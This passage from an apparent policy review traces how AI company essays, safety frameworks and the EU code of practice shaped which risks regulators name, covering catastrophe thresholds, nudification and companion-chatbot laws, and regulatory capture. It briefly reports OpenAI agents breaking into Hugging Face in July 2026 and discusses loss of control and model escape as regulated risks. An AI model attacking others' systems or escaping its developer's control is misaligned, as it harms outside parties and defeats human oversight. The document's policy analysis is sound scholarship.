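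The third move, "qualified acknowledgment", is to raise a risk and dismiss it before it can change the forecast. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of the physical world and a shortage of data. Barkett thinks these limits mainly serve to make the forecasts look calculated. Amodei guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a figure not based on any model. But the limits did restrain that forecast. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year because experiments take time and build on earlier results, a reason that Barkett's quotation omits.

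The fourth move, "implicit indispensability", makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors. Altman writes that "we" worked out how to turn sand into computer chips, as if all of humanity had done it, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Barkett may well be right that readers fill in the company's name themselves. This finding is hard to disprove, though, because a chief executive who praised the company openly would also be claiming that the world needs it.

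Barkett attributes the overlap partly to the two companies' shared position as leaders in a technology with enormous stakes and few rules, but concedes that imitation or market pressure may have contributed. Barkett includes no comparison case, and optimistic writers who don't run companies might use the same rhetoric. A few essays by academics or science journalists would show whether the rhetoric comes from running an AI company or is common to optimistic writing about technology. Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next, but this would help less because their leaders write under similar pressures.

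Barkett also chose two hopeful essays, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic had concentrated on risks until then, and developers' calls in 2026 to slow down are another kind of text. Barkett therefore has good evidence that these essays leave out commercial interests and other possible paths, but little evidence about what the companies leave out of their warnings.

### Slogans and rival manifestos

A larger body of company writing is less dramatic. Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025), in *Strategising imaginaries*, studied documents from 2017 to 2023 by companies based in China, Germany and the United States. They found that the companies relied on what they call "hedging" imaginaries, such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good", and spread these phrases through their own communications and through networks with other organisations. A summary of an earlier version, *Strategising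 Imaginaries of AI Governance* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2024), also lists "AI made in Europe".

According to the researchers, phrases such as "Responsible AI" help companies bridge political differences and cope with pressure from regulators. "Responsible AI" is vague enough that a government that wants economic growth and one that wants strong privacy rules can both support it. It does not commit anyone to a date or a particular future, so it is unlikely to stop officials from imagining other futures. It could more easily narrow the remedies they consider, if they come to think of responsibility as something that companies practise and governments encourage.

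Companies compete with others to describe the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the same set of questions, grouped under four dimensions, to compare one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on present harms such as discrimination and exploitation.

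| Dimension | MIRI, 2025 | Andreessen, 2023 | DAIR, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control development | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first; whoever controls AI gains power only briefly | Free markets, ambition and the people who build things | Solidarity, shared authorship and pay for people who take part in research |
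| Role of science and technology | AI takes over discovery, and humans lose control of it | Technology can solve any material problem | Technology is political, and sometimes people should refuse to build it |
| Determinism or human agency | Disaster is almost certain without a global "off switch" | Progress follows if governments keep out of the way | Inequality deepens unless communities gain power |

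The three camps disagree about almost everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that they share a deterministic outlook, since each sees the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This stretches the word "deterministic", because the outcome still depends on what people do. Still, each manifesto offers only one remedy, so an official persuaded by any of them would probably consider fewer remedies than before.

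None of the three texts comes from a company that builds leading AI models, so the study is better evidence of the competition corporate visions face than of the visions themselves. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, in which different groups held conflicting views of what AI is and how far the law should steer it. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, in *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, also describe competing imaginaries among people with a stake in AI in the United States, China and Germany.

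Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for the camps' assumptions in public policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 computing operations as a trigger for regulation, the same threshold that California later put in SB 53. They think the threshold reflects a belief that more computing power means more danger, and that this belief draws attention away from labour and economic harms. In their British example, by contrast, the government's AI Security Institute studies loss of control alongside bias and other present-day problems. They say they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and recommend interviews to find out.

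### Governments' own visions

Bareis and Katzenbach compared four national AI strategies, using 14 texts, almost all from 2017 to 2020, before the public had used ChatGPT. In all four, officials present AI as inevitable and say their country must lead. These claims are not quite consistent, since a leader can do little about a change that nobody can stop. Officials dealt with this by describing the outcome as uncertain, and added urgency by warning that rival countries would pull ahead.

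German officials planned to use AI mainly in manufacturing, and French officials in medicine and zero-emission transport. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry. Chinese planners hoped AI would detect "psychological changes" in groups of people early enough to keep society stable. A newer comparison, Spill's *How countries write their AI futures*, also finds that priorities don't follow the familiar blocs. It groups the United States with Bangladesh and Brazil, and China with India and Japan.

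The dates of the older strategies help in judging Barkett's argument. China's government called AI the driving force of a new industrial transformation in July 2017, seven years before Altman announced the Intelligence Age. The idea that AI is the next stage of history was therefore official policy in at least one country before the two essays appeared. Companies may still have suggested it to governments earlier. One of the American texts is a report on a White House summit about AI for American industry, and Bareis and Katzenbach cite studies in which businesses featured in news coverage of AI much more often than other groups. Even so, an official who found Altman's essay convincing in 2024 may have been reading an argument that a government had already made.

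Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, make a stronger accusation. Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as technical ones that technology can fix. The researchers examined three European Union documents: the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019, the AI Act of 2024 and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. They coded passages on eight dimensions:

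- the future that the writers want
- geopolitics
- the values that justify action
- who is responsible
- whether AI is a problem or a solution
- the policy areas involved
- the risks
- what AI is supposed to do

The expert group treated social and environmental well-being as a central concern, and warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning. Oleart and Flores Moleón found mostly technical procedure in the later code of practice. Under the supervision of the EU's AI Office, developers evaluate their models, write reports and release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria they define themselves. The researchers see a gradual drift across the three documents towards the industry's way of thinking, and argue that trust now depends on paperwork, where it once depended partly on public debate.

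They also claim that the AI Act never acknowledges AI's environmental costs or the workers who label its training data. The environmental part of this claim goes too far, because an annex to the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy use. A fairer criticism is that the Act only requires developers to record energy use, whereas the expert group wanted them to assess the effects on society and the environment.

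Better coding wouldn't make the three documents fully comparable, because ethics guidelines, a law and a compliance code do different jobs. The compliance code would be expected to contain more procedure and less philosophy. Oleart and Flores Moleón accept that the documents are not equivalent, but still treat their differences as a trend. Industry experts also sat on the group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, which critics at the time dismissed as "ethics washing". Yet the guidelines cover the widest range of concerns of the three documents, including the environment.

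The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025, which is not one of the three coded documents, provides better evidence. In it, the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". AI companies promote this kind of expectation in the same vocabulary. The Commission might have taken it from companies, from scientists or from other governments that feared falling behind.

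### Counting risks in a thousand documents

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to analyze AI governance documents because there were too many to read closely. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The pilot covered more than 950 of them. According to CSET, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic makes. An update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the work to more than 1,000 documents.

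The model rated how well each document covered each category in a list of AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which led the project, reported which categories were covered by the most documents and which by the fewest.

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
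| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact with one another, for example by colluding or by setting off a chain of errors. The pilot also counted industries, and public administration, scientific research and national security had the most coverage in the documents. Property and rental, the sector in which a landlord's software might turn down a tenant, was among the least covered, along with the arts and with hotels and restaurants.

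MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions against relying on one of its headline results, the high score for "governance failure", because the language model did not capture that concept well enough. The model also tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely contains a lot of language about governance. This error would inflate coverage, so it is more likely to hide a neglected risk than to make a covered risk look neglected. Six documents are a small sample for checking a method that classifies a thousand, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on a snapshot from 23 March 2026, says a systematic validation study is still in progress.

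Most of the documents come from the United States, and most of those are federal proposals, so the totals reflect what members of Congress and federal officials have suggested more than what the law requires. A bill that died in committee counts as much as the EU's AI Act. Readers interested in binding rules can filter the results by legislative status. The snapshot also predates July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident may since have drawn more attention to what agents do together.

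Low coverage in the archive doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is unregulated, because AGORA collects documents that directly address AI. It would not normally include a competition law that could break up an AI company, or a permit limiting a data centre's water use. The researchers suggest that coverage partly reflects how mature a topic is and how easily it fits existing legal concepts. That would explain the high score for privacy, which legislators were protecting long before chatbots existed. It explains the low score for concentration of power less well, since competition law is even older than privacy law.

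We can't tell from a count of documents whether the neglected risks deserve more attention. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk. They gave each of 18 categories more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes if current trends continue. If they are even roughly right, a government that prepared thoroughly for five risks would still neglect most of the dangerous ones.

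### Do the gaps match the companies' interests?

The map would support the narrowing theory if policy documents neglected the risks that companies prefer not to discuss, and there is some sign that they do. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares the risks covered by different governance documents and finds that companies' own frameworks are strong on technical safety but ignore market concentration, job losses and the capture of public institutions. The post explains this by arguing that safe products help a company keep growing, whereas no company will write binding rules about its own dominance. Concentration of power is also among the five least covered risks in the MIT map, and Barkett noticed that Altman and Amodei left their companies' commercial position out of their essays.

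Job losses match the map's low-scoring categories less neatly. The nearest one, the devaluation of human effort, is about AI-made work crowding out what people create and do, and the researchers' list puts falling employment elsewhere. Data centres cause environmental harm that companies might prefer to play down, so its low score fits the theory. But security scores highly in both companies' frameworks and public documents for an obvious reason unrelated to visions of the future: security breaches harm both companies and governments.

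Some overlap would occur by chance. If companies neglected five of the 24 risks at random and governments independently did the same, the two lists would share at least two risks about 27 per cent of the time, and at least three about 4 per cent of the time. One or two matches are therefore weak evidence of any connection. Even many matches would not establish who influenced whom, because companies and governments could both be following the same scientists, newspapers or voters.

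Published texts can't show whether companies gave regulators the phrase "trustworthy AI" or took it from them. Mao and colleagues found companies using the phrase between 2017 and 2023. The EU's expert group put it in the title of its 2019 guidelines, and legislators carried it into the AI Act. Companies could have introduced it through their members on the expert group, adopted it afterwards to please regulators, or both. The finished texts would look the same in each case, and Barkett's close reading has the same limit.

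Anthropic has publicly promoted AI welfare, the concern that AI systems might have interests that people could harm, and started a research programme on it in 2025. It is still among the least covered risks in the map. This suggests that companies don't simply set the agenda, but the evidence is weak because the programme was less than a year old at the time of the snapshot and other developers have shown less enthusiasm. Legislators may also find the idea too strange, or too unpopular with voters, to put in a bill.

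## Where the risks named in recent AI rules came from

Drafts can show when a risk was added to a rule or removed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three public drafts before its final version of July 2025. Discrimination was on the main list of risks in the first two drafts but not in the third.

### Tracing a risk backwards

To trace a risk, a researcher works back from the finished rule, through its drafts and the documents the drafters cite, to the earliest mention. The researcher has to look for the idea and not just one name for it. The EU's drafters called one risk "loss of control" in their first draft, "loss of human oversight" in their second and "loss of control" again in their third, so searching for either phrase alone would miss part of the history.

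An early mention of a risk explains little by itself about why it was regulated, because people name many risks that never reach a statute. The explanation also has to include what prompted officials to act when they did. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted Europe's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had not dealt with such models, and legislators added rules for them after the release.

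The researcher then checks whether someone else raised the risk earlier or had more of the officials' attention. For example, Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. AI companies therefore did not invent this fear, although they may have brought it to officials who had never read Turing. Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than a shared idea, because two committees can easily worry about biological weapons independently but will seldom describe them in the same unusual phrase.

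### Three drafts and a final text

The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Nine independent experts wrote the chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*.

About 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, more than two-thirds of them were academics and individual experts, and only 4 per cent were model developers. But the developers also had separate workshops, where CSIS expected the frankest discussions. The AI Act gives some basis for this arrangement, because it provides for developers to help write a code and for other groups only to support the process.

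The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024 and summarised in DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into loss of human oversight, which left five. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list to four by removing discrimination, the only risk that was dropped rather than merged into another.

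In the second draft, the drafters explained how they had chosen the risks. They looked for harms that could spread quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. They also asked whether major international reports recognised the risk, and whether developers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess it. That last test favours dangers that companies already measure, but discrimination passed it. The drafters removed discrimination and these practical tests in the same draft, so the tests cannot explain why they removed discrimination.

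The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has the same four dangers, now called "specified systemic risks": CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must treat all four as systemic. It must also list other risks that might be systemic, based on five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples given include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and concentration of power. The last two were added after the third draft.

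Commentators disagree about whether the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI still treats fundamental rights as secondary. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomes the final version for no longer doing so. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, also welcome the end of the two tiers, but ask the EU to add discrimination to the list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the code's four risks as largely traditional AI safety concerns, with almost no reference to fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the result an attempt to "split the difference".

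If a new model marks down job applicants because of their race, its developer has to consider discrimination, but may then drop that risk because older models did the same thing, so it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The developer can't drop the risk of biological weapons for any reason until it has analysed it. Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights, but they still decide whether those risks qualify for analysis.

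### The drafters' reasons and the objections

In notes to the third draft, the drafters explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought the rest of the AI Act and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets dealt with them better. Gilbert + Tobin summarise a related argument that a developer can't foresee everything others will build on its model, so the firms that build those products should answer for violations of rights.

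The AI Act partly supports the drafters. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The drafters called this specificity the core of the definition in a statement they made when the code was finished, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They also said they had written their chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. But the sentence of the Act that contains the definition also names harm to fundamental rights as an effect that can make a risk systemic. In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the Act protested in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that making the assessment of such risks voluntary "was never the intention".

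*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, examined the other laws. The platform law requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The digital markets law requires no such assessments. The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" products such as recruitment software, but the seller must address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from a large model rented from another firm, the seller may be able to do little about it. CDT adds that the code entitles the seller to only limited information about the model's training data.

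CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research finding that larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones, yet could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a direct counterexample to the drafters' argument, though one result about one dialect doesn't establish a general rule. CDT was wrong, however, to complain that the third draft left out environmental harm altogether, because the drafters had put the environment on the longer list.

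Later events weakened the case for taking discrimination off the list and relying on other laws to address it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk products, one of the protections that justified the removal, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July, so job applicants in Europe must wait longer for that protection. The drafters could not have known about the delay in March 2025.

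The drafters also had a commercial reason. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from campaigners and academics, quotes an explanation published alongside the third draft, in which the drafters said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting the kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that someone at a workshop for civil society groups spoke of the need to ask less of AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules kept the speaker anonymous, so the remark is weak evidence of what the drafters thought, much weaker than their own published explanation.

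### The lists that companies had already written

In a safety framework, a company names the dangers it will test its models for and says what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, promising to track cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and "model autonomy". Each of these corresponds to one of the four risks on the EU's final list.

| Risk | Companies' commitments to the White House, July 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 |
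|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Yes | Biological | Specified |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specified |
| Loss of control | Self-replication | Model autonomy | Autonomy, automated AI research | Specified |
| Manipulation | No | Persuasion | No | Specified |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | No | An example to consider |

In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comment on the first draft, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face suggested that the drafters chose these topics because they needed measures developers would agree to, and several of the largest developers had already published frameworks about them. Hugging Face thought the resulting list neglected the most likely harms, such as a mass outage caused by faulty AI-written code. It had an interest in the matter, since many of its users are small developers who would find it hard to test for remote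 dangers. CDT (2024), which had no such interest, complained the same month that the draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to rights.

The match with OpenAI's list is weak evidence of where the EU's drafters got manipulation as a risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, but the drafters kept manipulation in theirs three months later. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, after the EU had finished. The drafters also had a source in EU law, because the AI Act bans some manipulative techniques and the Commission had proposed such a ban in 2021. Their third draft defined the risk partly by reference to the Commission's guidelines on that ban.

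The wording of the other entries goes back to July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to a set of voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to test whether their systems could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". On cyberattacks, they listed vulnerability discovery, exploitation and "operational use". The G7 governments put very similar language into a code of conduct that October, and EU legislators then used it in the preamble to the AI Act. The final EU code still includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" in the design, development, acquisition and use of weapons, and "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use".

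Part of the EU's list probably descends from a text that companies helped to write, but officials negotiated that text with them, and it isn't clear who suggested which words. The companies also promised in 2023 to test for "bias and discrimination", and this promise was carried over with the others into the G7 code and the preamble to the AI Act. Discrimination is missing from the EU's list, so the drafters didn't simply copy the 2023 commitments.

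The companies left discrimination out of their own frameworks. The 5Rights letter lists nine frameworks that the drafters had cited, and finds that only one contained a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The companies knew about the risk of discrimination. In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind had published a list of 21 risks from language models, and its first group was discrimination, exclusion and toxic language.

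Governments also helped shape the frameworks. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, British ministers asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out practices for them to consider. The request focused on the frontier organisations that posed the highest risks. A company that responded with a plan for biological weapons and cyberattacks was doing what the government had asked.

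Academic papers are the other possible origin, but academics and company staff wrote some of the most important papers together. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber offence, manipulation, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation. Eight of them closely match capabilities that the EU's drafters list as possible sources of systemic risk. The overlap is unsurprising, since Bengio and Markus Anderljung helped write both texts.

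A few dozen people moved between companies and academia, so it is difficult to say which group influenced the code. The pattern fits a vanguard vision, in which a small group of experts promotes a future before the public notices it, better than it fits a company imposing its views on officials. The wider academic literature was much more varied. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review published in the same month as the code's second draft, sorted the risks researchers had written about into 13 categories, including discrimination and environmental harm as well as loss of control.

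Rules also influence companies. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers by the independent evaluation group METR, draws mainly on the EU code and less on existing company policies and SB 53. A company that writes its first framework from this template will name the EU's four risks, and a researcher who later compares the two documents may mistakenly think the EU took those risks from the company.

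Company frameworks had a clearer effect on the code's procedures. ALLAI complains that the frameworks and reports the code requires are much like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already produced. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the code will push leading developers towards safer practice. Both can be right, because the code turns promises that companies could once abandon at will into a way of complying with the law.

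### How many deaths make a catastrophe

American legislators have mostly defined AI catastrophes by size, measured in casualties and financial damage. Scholars and companies had done the same in 2023.

| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, May 2023 | Tens of thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
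| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
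| Anthropic's reported proposal, October 2026 | 50 or more killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

Legislators may have taken the idea of measuring disasters in deaths and dollars from this earlier work, but they did not take its numbers. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's, so a state that copied the companies' figures would have covered far fewer disasters. New York also moved towards California rather than the companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

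The details of Anthropic's proposal come from press reports of private talks, not from a published bill. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) relays an account in Politico. Under the reported proposal, an outside monitor working under the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat to officials, who would decide whether to take the evidence to a federal judge. Only three dangers would count: the release of a biological weapon, a cataclysmic cyberattack, and a model that escapes its developer's control.

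SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal set almost the same threshold for different purposes. California uses it to decide which risks a developer has to assess and disclose, while Anthropic would use it to decide when the government may block a model. It is reasonable to set a higher threshold for banning a product than for requiring a report on it. A legislator who copied the number without considering its purpose could end up with a reporting duty that is too narrow or a power to ban that is too broad.

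Suppose a model gives someone expert help with a nerve gas attack that kills 60 people. SB 53 would cover this attack. New York's bill as passed would not have, because fewer than 100 people died. The attack would also fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though OpenAI tracks chemical weapons because a larger attack could kill thousands. Anthropic's proposal might not cover it either, since the only weapons Wilkins mentions are biological.

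If criminals directed a model step by step while it stole $2 billion, neither SB 53 nor New York's original bill would cover the theft, because both count such crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human involvement. The theft would also fall far below OpenAI's financial threshold. Anthropic's proposal might cover it, depending on what counts as a cataclysmic cyberattack.

Finally, suppose employers use a model that illegally rejects a million applicants, each of whom loses $2,000 in wages. The total loss is again $2 billion, but none of these texts covers it, because it results from a million separate decisions and involves no weapon, cyberattack or escape. Discrimination law would still apply, but each applicant would have to discover the discrimination and bring a case, and nobody would have been required to check for the problem in advance.

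### Rules that followed a visible harm

Legislators have also written rules about harms that companies rarely mention in their accounts of the future. One such harm comes from nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic naked image. Journalists exposed an early one, DeepNude, in 2019. In 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used a similar app on more than 20 local girls.

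CSIS noted that the drafters of the EU code asked for views on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images in their first draft. In the third draft, they put both on the optional list. 5Rights warned in an April 2025 letter that companies could then treat protection from such abuse as a business decision. The final code includes both as examples that signatories must draw on when they look for systemic risks.

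Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs posted on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. EU legislators responded by adding a ban on nudification to an amendment that the Commission had proposed mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

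xAI had signed the code's safety chapter, which names these images but does not include them among its four specified risks. Including them would have obliged the company to analyse the danger properly, but that might not have changed what happened, because the EU could not enforce the underlying duties until August 2026.

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, followed the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 parents in California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. New York enacted a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California followed in October with SB 243.

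SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. The law has no casualty threshold, so even one person injured by a violation can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53, which sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties.

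OpenAI's staff had raised this danger in August 2024, writing in a safety report on the model GPT-4o that users might come to rely on it emotionally. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described such attachments in 1976, after watching people confide in a simple chatbot he had written. But OpenAI did not track emotional reliance in its Preparedness Framework, and legislators acted only after parents had gone to court.

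Companies had warned for years of the general danger behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been tracking the risks of cyberattacks and model autonomy since 2023, but this did not prevent the attack. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A judgment could establish what care a developer owes to outsiders, even without a new rule. OpenAI's earlier warnings may help the state, because a company that has published a plan for a danger will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

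Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, had been one of the list's sharpest critics. In its December 2024 comments on the EU code, it called loss of control speculative because nobody had yet defined it clearly or explained how it would lead to harm. That was a fair description of the evidence then, and Hugging Face had accepted that cyberattacks were better grounded. But the companies had informed the drafters well about loss of control. Regulators who had followed Hugging Face's advice and waited for stronger evidence of that risk would have been less prepared for what happened in July 2026.

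The break-in killed nobody, so it was not a catastrophe as SB 53 describes one unless it did more than $1 billion of damage. It could still be evidence that a worse break-in is possible, and the law requires developers to assess that risk.

Regulators wrote rules for risks with expert or corporate backers before anyone had died from them, but they addressed nudification and companion chatbots only after there were victims. There is a good argument for some of this difference, since a government can't wait for an engineered pandemic before it acts but can correct a rule on chatbots after the first lawsuits. The argument would be more convincing if officials had weighed the two kinds of harm and decided to wait on the second. European officials did discuss intimate images, but they left companies to decide whether the risk was systemic.

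Early warnings about loss of control and companion chatbots came decades before the events that made officials act. For the other risks, the gap is a few years at most.

| Rule | Risk | Early namer | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 2025 | CBRN weapons | Drug researchers who showed in 2022 that their software could design toxic chemicals; for general-purpose models, companies and the White House in 2023 | ChatGPT, then the AI Act's deadline for a code |
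| EU code, 2025 | Loss of control | Alan Turing, 1951 | The same |
| EU code, 2025 | Cyber offence | Academics, campaigners and OpenAI staff in a joint report on malicious uses of AI, 2018 | The same |
| EU code, 2025 | Harmful manipulation | The same 2018 report; the European Commission, 2021 | The same |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Catastrophes above a set number of casualties or dollars | Academics and company staff, 2023 | No single disaster; in California, the veto of SB 1047 |
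| EU nudification ban, 2026 | Fake intimate images | Journalists, 2019 | Grok's images, around the start of 2026 |
| Companion chatbot laws, 2025 | Emotional dependence and self-harm | Joseph Weizenbaum, 1976, on emotional attachment | Teenagers' deaths and their parents' lawsuits |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 2026 | Cyberattack by a developer's own agents | OpenAI and other developers, 2023 | The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 |

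## Lobbying records and the dispute over companies' warnings

Drafts of a rule seldom show who asked for a change, so researchers use lobbying registers, interviews and news reports to learn what companies tell officials. An unusually public case came in September 2026, when the heads of four leading AI developers agreed that AI was advancing too fast and President Trump dismissed the idea.

### Counting the signs of capture

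Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms that can produce it, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence on public discourse and knowledge. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common categories included influence on discourse and evasion of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

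The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their counts also depend on what journalists can see. Lobbyists work mostly in private, while a chief executive's speech is news, so a count of news reports will make speeches look more important. Of the 25 articles they picked from a collection about capture, 40 per cent mentioned lobbying, compared with only 3 per cent of the other 75, which were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

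The definition of capture is broad too. Its mechanisms include "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and the team found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, and another pair might have settled them differently.

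The study's readers found arguments that served to justify capture in 49 articles, which they grouped into 11 types. The leading ones were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the nation's interest or competitiveness is at stake. None of the 11 is a warning of catastrophe, although the period covers the Bletchley Park summit, which focused on catastrophic risk. The readers may not have thought of a warning as an excuse for capture. Still, the corporate vision that most often accompanied pressure on regulators in these articles was a promise of growth that regulation would hinder.

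Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way the industry influences policy, 13 named advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 named influence over academics. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none, but some feared rules that stressed certain goals at the expense of others, which is close to narrowing the risks regulators consider. These are expert opinions from 2024, before the second Trump administration began and California passed SB 53.

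### Money and meetings

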